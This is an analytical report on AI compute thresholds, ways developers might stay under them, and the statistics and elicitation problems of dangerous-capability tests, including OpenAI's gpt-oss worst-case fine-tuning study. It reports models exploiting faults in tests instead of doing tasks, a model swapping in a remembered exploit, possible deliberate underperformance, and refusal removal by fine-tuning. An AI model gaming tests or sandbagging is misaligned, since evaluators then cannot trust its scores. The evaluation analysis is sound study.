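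Nvidia then designed products to stay under the new lines. In China it sold a slower gaming card, the RTX 4090 D, which scored just under 4,800. For data centers it made the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368. The lighter requirement began at 2,400 for chips of its density, so the H20 needed neither a license nor a notification under the performance rules. The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload* presents the H20 as part of a cycle in which American officials answered each workaround with another rule.

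The rewrite did make Nvidia's compliant chip much worse for training. Nvidia had reduced only interconnect speed to make the A800, while the H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing performance. But the H20 also had a fast interconnect and more memory bandwidth than the H100, which made it good at running trained models. That mattered more as reasoning models became popular. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a license for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. This brought back interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, which BIS had dropped in 2023. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant licenses.

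*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) offers two hypotheses that fit this history. One is that when regulators move a threshold after seeing companies gather below it, the companies may search for the edge of the new rule. The other is that better-designed rules reduce harm mainly by making the edge less attractive. The density limit did this by raising the left side of the formula. Nvidia could still stay under the limit, but it had to give up far more performance.

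### Could AI developers do the same?

No public evidence proves that any AI developer has kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid legal duties. The techniques for doing this are common, but developers have an obvious innocent reason to use them, since computation is expensive. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the EU's threshold amount, so a company trying only to avoid the EU's duties could have used almost three times as much.

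The simplest method is to stop training early. A developer that needs to cut only 4% of its training compute loses about two weeks of progress at the rate Epoch AI estimated, so even modest duties could outweigh the loss. Regulators have more reason to worry about methods that lower the compute count but leave the capability intact, because almost any duty gives a developer a reason to use them.

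Distillation is the most important of these. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a student model can match its teacher with up to about ten times less computation. They describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold but releases only a student below it. The EU's rules exclude the teacher's training from the student's total, but they may still apply to the teacher. According to the European Commission, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells in the EU. It is unsettled whether teaching another model counts as such a process. Companies do distill smaller models from larger ones, but nobody has shown that a company did so to escape the law.

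A developer could also add new parameters to a small trained model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the computation. Under the EU guidelines, the computation used to train the original parameters still counts toward the total. Even so, the finished model may fall below the threshold when an equally capable one trained from scratch would have exceeded it.

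Splitting the work among several models is harder to police. Suppose a company trains three specialists with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, one for planning, one for writing code and one for using tools, and sells them as a single agent. The total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but no single model crosses the EU threshold. The Commission's rule for merged models doesn't extend to separate models that pass work to one another. This is only a possibility, and today a company would usually do better to train one large general model, which tends to be more useful than several smaller ones.

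Companies could divide the work between legal entities instead. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that when duties increase with assessed risk, firms have reason to move functions across organizational boundaries and reduce their formal exposure more than their actual impact. The EU guidelines block the simplest version of this by counting training done on the original developer's behalf toward the original model, so hiring a contractor or setting up a subsidiary to do the last round of fine-tuning shouldn't help. An independent partner falls under the more generous one-third rule. The Commission suggests that control of the model's weights may help show which case applies.

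Finally, a developer can train a model less and have it compute for longer on each answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this extra computation triggers no duties under any existing compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each request can make up for about 100 times less training. But they doubt that many companies would exploit the gap, because every answer becomes more expensive. That is a good argument about a chatbot with millions of users, but it is less reassuring about someone trying to design a weapon, who may need only a few very good answers.

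Efficiency gains can also put a model below the threshold when its developer isn't trying to avoid it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model is below the threshold because its developer found a better training method or because the developer deliberately kept it there on legal advice.

### Rules against avoidance

Counting every stage of training is the easiest remedy to defend, and the EU and California already do much of it. It is harder to decide how much fine-tuning by another company should count. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a limit of 15% of the original training computation, in response to a US executive order that is no longer in force. They started from a published scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to its training computation raised to the power of −0.15. They took a 2% fall in error as the smallest improvement that could be reliably detected. A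 fall of that size requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original computation. They rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

By the same formula, a company that stops just short of the EU's one-third limit can reduce the error by about 4%, twice the smallest detectable improvement. Judged by prediction error, the EU limit is therefore moderately loose, but prediction error is often the wrong measure for dangerous capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation, and a percentage limit low enough to cover that method would be unworkable.

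Pistillo and Villalobos make two proposals for distillation. A student model could face the heavier duties whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or the threshold for students could be ten times lower. The first would cover many tiny models that run on phones and pose little danger, yet it would have missed DeepSeek's distilled models, because their teacher was below the EU threshold. The second would have caught the strongest of those models. But the tenfold discount is an estimate for distillation alone, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest different discounts for enlarged models and for extra computation per answer. A law like this would need a new entry for each new technique, and it would make no adjustment for a developer that got the same reduction in computation from better training data.

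CSET notes that BIS has always measured the performance of a whole circuit board, so a manufacturer can't avoid the chip rules by mounting several weaker chips on one board. An AI law could likewise count together the training of models that a company and its affiliates sell as one system. It would need an exception for minor components, such as a small model that only transcribes speech.

A broader option is an anti-avoidance clause, which lets a regulator disregard an arrangement whose purpose is to escape a law. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates large online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay under its size thresholds. The AI Act does not appear to have an equivalent for its compute threshold. If it did, the Commission would have to prove purpose, and a developer could nearly always say that it was saving money. The best evidence might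 come from the estimates that developers are supposed to make before training. If a developer planned a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but trained three models of 4 × 10^24 after meeting with lawyers, it would struggle to give another reason for the change. The clause should not apply to a developer that simply trained a smaller, weaker model.

Such a clause would deter some deliberate schemes but would not cover efficient models built in good faith. Regulators need a power that depends on what a model can do, like the Commission's power of designation, to cover those models. Both remedies also need reliable figures, but developers currently report their own computation.

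A smaller jump in duties at a threshold gives companies less reason to stay just below it. In 2019 American regulators replaced the single large-bank category above $50 billion with four categories whose duties increased in steps. Siedlarek and Wang's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* found less bunching below $50 billion afterwards. One would expect this once regulators had removed that line, so the result mainly confirms that the rules had caused the bunching. A lighter tier also has a threshold that companies can stay under, as the H20 shows, although they gain less by doing so.

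Developers could avoid capability thresholds in a different way. A developer that knows the questions on a biology test could filter the topics they cover out of its training data. The threshold has worked if this removes the dangerous ability, but if it removes only the knowledge tested, the score falls and the danger remains. An outside evaluator can make it harder to game the test by keeping the questions confidential or replacing them regularly. However, fewer experts can check the quality of confidential questions, and each new test needs a new cutoff, so a model could move across the line only because a different panel of experts set it. Evaluators could reduce that problem by keeping some confidential questions the same from year to year and publishing what ability they are testing and how they set the cutoff.

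## Measurement error in dangerous-capability tests

GPT-6 Sol's score of 79.2% corresponds to 47.5 correct answers out of 60, half an answer short of the 48 needed to reach the 80% cutoff. The half probably comes from a tie or from averaging, because OpenAI takes the model's most common answer over 32 attempts at each question. Sol could easily have reached the cutoff with a slightly different set of questions, and there is a standard statistical method for estimating how likely that was.

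### The standard error of a score

A novice trying to build a weapon would not ask these 60 particular questions. The score matters as an estimate of how the model would do on the many similar questions that someone might ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accordingly treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error is the typical gap between a model's score on such a sample and its score on the whole population. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

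SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions.

Sol's standard error is the square root of 0.792 × 0.208 / 60, which is about 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so Sol's runs from 68.9% to 89.5%. If OpenAI repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true score. Sol's shortfall of 0.8 points is less than a sixth of one standard error, so the result is almost no evidence about which side of 80% the true score is on, and a score of 80.8% would have been equally weak evidence.

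GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, scored 69.2% on the same test, almost 11 points below the cutoff. Its standard error is 6.0 points, and its interval runs from 57.5% to 80.9%, which includes the cutoff. The Wilson formula, which works better for short tests, gives an interval of 56.7% to 79.4%, which excludes it. Whether Luna is clearly below the cutoff therefore depends on which of two textbook formulas is used. OpenAI uses Wilson intervals in some of its other tests, but it published Sol's and Luna's biology scores in a table without intervals.

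The same arithmetic applies to a test of whether models can speed up AI research. OpenAI's High threshold in that area is the ability of a "performant mid-career research engineer", and one test consists of 41 real bugs that took the company's researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), with a standard error of 6.5 points and an interval from 65.4% to 90.7%. OpenAI reports that Astra was below the cutoff score but doesn't state the cutoff in the text of its system card. It also describes the result as below the High threshold in the main text but below the Critical threshold in an appendix. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how narrowly Astra missed the cutoff, and any cutoff up to about 91% would be inside the interval.

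Short tests can still detect large changes. GPT-5.5, released earlier in 2026, had a median score of 50.5% on the same tasks. Astra's lead is more than 27 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Telling 79.2% from 80% is much harder. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and shrinking the 95% margin to 0.8 points would take about 10,000. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, which under plausible assumptions is enough to reliably detect a three-point difference between two models. OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology have 646 questions in total.

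### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula works only if the questions are independent of one another. In OpenAI's test on unpublished laboratory protocols, 156 questions cover only 52 protocols, three on each, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three wrong. If the three answers always stood or fell together, the test would in effect have 52 questions, and Sol's standard error on it would be 6.9 points instead of 4.0. Miller's correction for this is

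SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. The extra term is positive when a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together. Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models on three public tests and found standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as the simple formula gives.

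A model can also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

Var(score) = (V + W/K)/n

Here V is the variation in difficulty between questions, W is the average randomness in the answers to a single question, and K is the number of times the model answers each question. More attempts reduce only the part of the variance that comes from W. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, W is twice V, so unlimited attempts would remove two-thirds of the variance. OpenAI's majority vote over 32 attempts also removes most of the randomness, but it increases V because it turns nearly every question into a consistent success or failure. The simple formula is therefore still about right for Sol's 79.2%.

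Grading mistakes are a different kind of problem because adding questions doesn't reduce them. Suppose that graders wrongly reject 3% of correct answers and wrongly accept 1% of incorrect ones. A model that deserves 80% will score 77.8% on average, however long the test is. OpenAI found a fault of this kind in a public test of how well models find software bugs. The automatic grader could not reliably trace a model's result to the intended flaw, which limited how high models could score, so OpenAI replaced the grader.

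Evaluators sometimes can't agree on what counts as a correct answer. The nonprofit METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the tests instead of doing the task. According to R&D World, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

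Contamination, where test material appears in a model's training data, usually raises scores. On a test built from 41 older flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100% and GPT-6 Sol 81.7%. OpenAI thinks these results may be inflated. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. Both models did far worse on the test of recently disclosed flaws, which became public after Astra's training data ended. The test of older flaws gives partial credit, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but partial credit can't explain Astra's perfect score.

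A test becomes saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than GPT-5.6 Sol, had the best score in that family on the 60-question test (84.1% after adjusting for refusals), but the older GPT-5.5 had scored higher. OpenAI thought saturation and noise might explain this. A saturated test also can't put an upper limit on ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure how long a problem Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning, but the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. One estimate was 7.2 hours, with a 95% interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper bound.

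### The cutoff is an estimate too

The cutoff can be uncertain as well as the model's score. Three of OpenAI's four High cutoffs in biology are estimates of the 80th percentile of expert performance, the score that four in five experts fall below. OpenAI based one estimate on 36 virologists, one on 19 scientists and one on 12 scientists.

With 12 people, the 80th percentile is close to the third-highest score. If someone drew 12 scientists at random from a large population, there is a 95% chance that the third-best would rank between about the 52nd and the 95th percentile of that population. For the corresponding member of a panel of 36, the range is roughly the 64th to the 90th. There is also a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 scientists are below the population's true 80th percentile, in which case even the panel's best score would be too low a cutoff. The panels weren't random samples, so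 the real uncertainty is probably greater.

To convert this into points on the test, one needs to know how widely experts' scores vary. The virologists averaged 22.1%, and their 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to a cutoff of 31%. If their scores followed a bell curve, the standard deviation was about 11 points. The standard error of an estimated percentile is approximately

SE(cutoff) ≈ √(q(1 − q)/m) / f

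where q is 0.8, m is the number of experts and f is the height of the bell curve at that percentile. If experts' scores vary as widely on the other tests, this gives 2.6 points for 36 experts, 3.6 for 19 and 4.5 for 12.

An error of that size in the cutoff can change a result that otherwise looks clear. Sol scored 44.4% on the test of published protocols, against a cutoff of 54%. The standard error of its score is 4.8 points, so if the cutoff is treated as exact, Sol falls two standard errors short, just enough to count as a clear miss at the 95% level. Including the cutoff's standard error of 3.6 points raises the total to √(4.8² + 3.6²), or 6.0 points. The gap is then 1.6 standard errors, too small to count as a clear miss at that level.

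Small panels and short tests may also bias the cutoff upward. Each expert's score depends partly on luck, which spreads the scores out. The 80th-percentile score therefore tends to be higher than the average score of an expert at the 80th percentile of skill. A model could match that expert and still score below the cutoff, which is a false negative.

The tacit-knowledge cutoff is 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers, so those answers were marked wrong on 12 of the 60 questions. The experts may have been mistaken, since the questions are deliberately obscure. But if the answer key is wrong on one of the 12, a model could lose more points for answering that question correctly than Sol needed to reach the cutoff.

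Test cutoffs based on expert surveys can be wrong even when the survey is large. For two earlier tests of the Critical level in biology, OpenAI set cutoffs of 30% and 90% with the help of a survey of 20 experts, and it has since decided to retire both tests. It published the cutoffs but not how much the experts' answers varied. Surveying more people would reduce the effect of individual opinions, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most experts in the field share about which score signals danger.

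### Combining several tests

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to use several evaluations and other sources of evidence together to judge whether a model has reached a biosafety threshold, though it acknowledges that the field doesn't yet know which combination is enough. These are the results for the GPT-6 family on OpenAI's four tests for the High level. The figures in parentheses count Astra's refusals as correct answers. OpenAI does not state whether it adjusted Sol's and Luna's scores the same way.

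| Test | Questions | Cutoff | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) | 45.3% | 38.6% |

If one score above a cutoff were enough, all three models would be High. If a model had to pass at least three of the four tests, only Astra would be High, and only with the adjustment for refusals. If it had to pass all four, none would be. OpenAI has not announced how many tests a model must pass, but it classed all three as High.

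Suppose each test wrongly flags 10% of models below the capability threshold and misses 20% of those above it (these rates are invented). If the tests err independently, the rules perform as follows.

| Rule for classing a model as High | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Any test above its cutoff | 34% | 0.2% |
| At least two | 5% | 3% |
| At least three | 0.4% | 18% |
| All four | 0.01% | 59% |

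The first row comes from 1 − 0.9⁴ and 0.2⁴, and the others from the same kind of calculation. Adding a fifth test makes the classification stricter under an "any test" rule but more lenient under an "all tests" rule. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the quality of any one test, and a developer that picks the rule after seeing the scores can get almost any classification it wants.

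These figures are too optimistic because they assume that the tests err independently. All four tests measure troubleshooting or practical laboratory knowledge, and the same company runs them on the same model with similar methods. Astra's refusals lowered its reported score on all four, by 4 to 27 points. If a shared fault pushes all four scores below their cutoffs for one dangerous model in ten, and the tests otherwise err independently, with each still missing 20% of dangerous models overall, the "any test" rule misses 10% of them instead of 0.2%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the rule would miss 20%, the same as a single test.

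Counting passes also leaves out how far each score is from its cutoff. Sol is about seven standard errors above the virology cutoff, two above the cutoff for unpublished protocols, two below the one for published protocols, and practically level with the one for tacit knowledge. Luna is also far above the virology cutoff, but it passes on unpublished protocols by only 2.2 points, which is little more than half a standard error even before allowing for related questions or for the panel of 12. In a count of two out of four, this narrow pass carries the same weight as the virology result.

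A weighted average of the distances would use more of the evidence, but someone would have to choose the weights. Both models look well over the threshold if virology troubleshooting is the best guide to danger, but the case that they are over it is weaker if published protocols are the better guide. Which test is closer to what a real attacker would need can't be determined statistically.

### From test scores to laboratory work

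A test is precise if repeating it gives nearly the same score, and valid if the score tracks the ability people are worried about. One test that OpenAI is retiring was fairly precise but not very valid. It had 550 tasks in which a model designed DNA sequences, and the simple formula gives Astra's score of 11.3% a standard error of only about 1.4 points. But other AI models graded the designs by predicting how they would behave, and nobody checked the predictions in a laboratory. OpenAI concluded that a better score could come from copying the grading models' mistakes.

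The four High tests measure knowledge of how to fix a failed experiment, not success in the laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough for an attack, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. To measure whether a model helps non-experts troubleshoot, the Forum recommends uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with or without the model and researchers compare the results.

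The research organization Active Site ran such a trial in a real laboratory from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet, on tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap, in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

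Given these results, a score above the virology cutoff doesn't show that a model gives novices a large practical advantage. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the virology test, well above the 31% cutoff. Models of that generation could answer questions about failed experiments better than most virologists, but they did not clearly help novices finish the work.

But the trial is also weak evidence of safety. The standard error formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +6 points for the difference in completion rates, so the data are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate or lowering it. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%. The novices also had limited time to learn to get good help from the models, whereas a determined attacker could practice for longer.

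Trials are also slow. Active Site's took about three months to run and another six to publish, and by September 2026 OpenAI was classifying models several generations newer than those the novices had used. OpenAI released Astra ten weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol first reached outside users. A developer that waited for such a trial each time would have classified models more slowly than it released them. A trial large enough to give a clear result would probably take even longer.

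## When testers fail to bring out what a model can do

Even a large, perfectly graded test shows only what a model did under the conditions its testers chose. A model that completes a task can do it, unless it cheated or guessed. But failure can have several causes: the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of time, or needed a tool that an attacker would have given it. Chance can raise or lower a score, but weak elicitation lowers it, and adding questions doesn't correct for that. OpenAI therefore calls its results for GPT-6 Astra a lower bound, and says that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could raise them. A model might also hold back on purpose, which is a separate problem.

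### Refusals

On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, whether Astra reaches the cutoff of 48 correct answers depends on how refusals are scored. Its unadjusted score is 38 correct answers (63.33%). OpenAI's adjusted score also counts as successes the 16 questions that Astra refused or answered only in part for safety reasons, which raises the total to 54 (90.00%). Astra got the other six wrong. On the other three High tests in biology, Astra stays on the same side of the cutoff under either scoring rule.

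The adjusted score is an upper bound because it counts all 16 refused questions as correct, including any Astra would have got wrong. Each question has four options, so guessing would have added about four correct answers, for a total score of 70%. Astra needed ten of the 16 to reach the cutoff. It was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, or 86%, so it would probably have reached it unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest. They could be, since a model is most likely to refuse the questions closest to weapons work. SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, uses a third rule and drops refused questions from the total. That would give Astra 86% here, but it assumes Astra would have done equally well on the questions it refused.

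The more a model refuses, the less these scores measure what it can do. A model that refused everything would score 0% under one scoring rule and 100% under the other. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of its scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

A helpful-only model avoids the problem because it tries to answer. OpenAI reports scores from a helpful-only version of Astra on several tests for the Critical level, in areas where it has trained the ordinary model to refuse many requests. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42, with a cutoff of 0.75), but worse at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 against 0.40, with a cutoff of 0.60). Removing refusals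 takes additional training, which can change other abilities too, and some of the difference may be noise. A helpful-only score is therefore still a lower bound. OpenAI's summary table gives whichever result is closer to the cutoff. This makes sense because the higher of two lower bounds is more informative.

### Prompts, tools and computation

Testers usually run an agent inside a scaffold and stop it after a set number of tokens, and both choices affect the score. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the model sometimes spent most of an attempt running an automated script but failed to print the results, so it got no information from the run. An attacker watching the run could have corrected this at once. METR had allowed Opus 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, and it considered whether the commercial scaffolds needed more.

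The effect of a larger token budget is easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied this on hacking tasks with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

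AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate rises by an average of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would score 17.5% with 10 million tokens, just below a policy cutoff of 20%, and would reach the cutoff with about 14 million. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so almost any attacker could afford the extra tokens.

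Newer models gain more from a large token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length is also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year will therefore underestimate each generation by more than the last.

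The gain varies greatly from one test to another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI paper behind some of these results, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed six models much more inference compute than usual on five public tests.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
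| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software tests rose little partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. When AISI started from a budget of 1 million tokens instead, it found a gain of about 25% on the same two tests. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models hardly improved even with about 600 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

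AISI thinks more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. A hacker can see whether an exploit works, but someone asking why a virus culture failed may have to wait days to find out. Tests that allow little computation are therefore likely to understate hacking ability more than biological knowledge.

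The budget can change which of two models looks more dangerous. On ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits, GPT-6 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol when both used a similar number of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol could use far more tokens, and its best score was 30.3%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol. In a July note, METR (2026) argues that a score at one level of spending is unsatisfactory if returns haven't leveled off, and suggests measuring how fast performance rises with spending. Evaluators could use that rate to estimate how much more spending it would take for a model just below a threshold to reach it.

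### The gpt-oss study

To find out what fine-tuning adds, a tester has to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The unmodified model was below the High cutoffs in all three of the company's risk categories, but anyone could retrain it after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

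They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted for the model to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges.

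The main comparison for the retrained model was o3, which OpenAI had classed as below High. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. Across four tests by SecureBio, the two scored about the same. On the published protocols, the retrained model stayed below the 54% cutoff despite training aimed at that skill. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts didn't raise its score on the tacit-knowledge test.

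Fine-tuning improved hacking performance even less. The original model rarely refused these tasks, and the retrained one rarely used its browser. Most of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits and abandoning promising approaches. It remained three points behind o3 on professional-level challenges, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without help. Other methods, such as sampling several next steps and picking the best, added four points at most.

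OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI also compared the retrained model with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most biology tests at least one of them already scored close to it. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights on August 5, 2025.

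The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because o3 was itself close to the High threshold, as METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers, noted. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, falling short only on the one that used published protocols. OpenAI was therefore judging one model just below the threshold by comparing it with another, and much of the case depended on a single test of 108 questions. During the study, OpenAI added its test on unpublished protocols, and every model it tried also scored below the cutoff on that test.

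The result on tacit knowledge depended on how OpenAI set the cutoff. None of the models reached 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. But all of them beat 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts, which is the kind of cutoff OpenAI uses for its other High biology tests. By that standard, even Astra's unadjusted score of 63.33% would narrowly pass.

METR's main criticism was that OpenAI hadn't published what a model must score to count as High. OpenAI first said that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it didn't share. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including all four of the urgent ones about elicitation. The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days. OpenAI also didn't ask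 METR about better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the weights.

Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also didn't train the model on the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Doing so might not have helped much, since o4-mini, a similar model trained on about twice as much biology data, did no better on biology tests.

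The study gives fairly good evidence that an attacker with these resources could not have pushed gpt-oss far beyond o3 using 2025 methods. It gives weaker evidence that the model was below OpenAI's High threshold, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI drew that line.

### From a gap to a margin

Testers can only try techniques that exist at the time of the test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much later techniques improve a model. They reviewed five types of published enhancement: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data. They expressed the benefit of each enhancement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement.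 Most enhancements had a gain of more than five, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from published results, not new experiments, and each applied only to the tasks the enhancement helped with.

METR (2024) recommended a safety margin to cover such gains, whether they come from the developer before its next round of tests or from outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. In its simplest form, the rule is to treat a model as over the threshold if

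S + G ≥ C

where S is the best score the testers obtained, G is the gain they expect before the next test, and C is the cutoff.

Suppose a model scores 70% against a cutoff of 80%, and each doubling of training computation adds 3 points (these numbers are invented). An enhancement equivalent to five times the training computation, or 2.3 doublings, would add 7 points and bring the model to 77%. One equivalent to 20 times, or 4.3 doublings, would add 13 points and bring it to 83%. Both factors are within the range that Davidson and colleagues found, so whether the model crosses the threshold depends on which estimate is used. GPT-6 Sol, at 79.2%, would cross it with almost any positive value of G.

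G should include only gains that the testers haven't already captured. A developer that has tested a helpful-only model with a good scaffold and a large budget needs a smaller allowance than one that ran a single prompt. The allowance can also be smaller if the developer tests again in three months instead of a year. For an open-weight model, G has to cover every later improvement, because the developer can't recall the weights after a new test. Forecasts of G are poor. Two researchers, Eli and Joel, drafted a forecasting method and warned that their draft contained a lot of guesswork.

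Anthropic once built an allowance of this kind into its testing schedule. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect that May required a full assessment if, since the last one, a model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute takes account of better algorithms as well as the number of operations, so a model with four times the effective compute performs as if its developer had trained the earlier model with four times the computation.

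Between assessments, Anthropic's models could gain almost a factor of four in effective compute and almost six months of new techniques without another full test. To pass, a model had to be far enough below the threshold that it was unlikely to reach it without "surprising advances" in widely accessible enhancements. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next round. If it couldn't show that the margin was large enough, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. In the invented example, a fourfold increase in compute is two doublings, or 6 points, so a model would have to score below 74% before any allowance for six months of better elicitation.

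Anthropic measured the second part in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate these improvements, so six months is a rough substitute for G. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a single good enhancement could be worth more than the fourfold increase in compute. A footnote allowed the official in charge of the policy to limit further training of a model "just barely below the threshold" to less than a fourfold increase in compute until stronger safeguards were ready. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, uses the same fourfold and six-month figures.

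### How much effort is realistic?

A developer that combines the best possible elicitation with a generous allowance for later gains may greatly overstate what ordinary misusers can achieve. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, and few novices have a million dollars and a reinforcement learning system to use for elicitation. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, even from models that did well on written tests.

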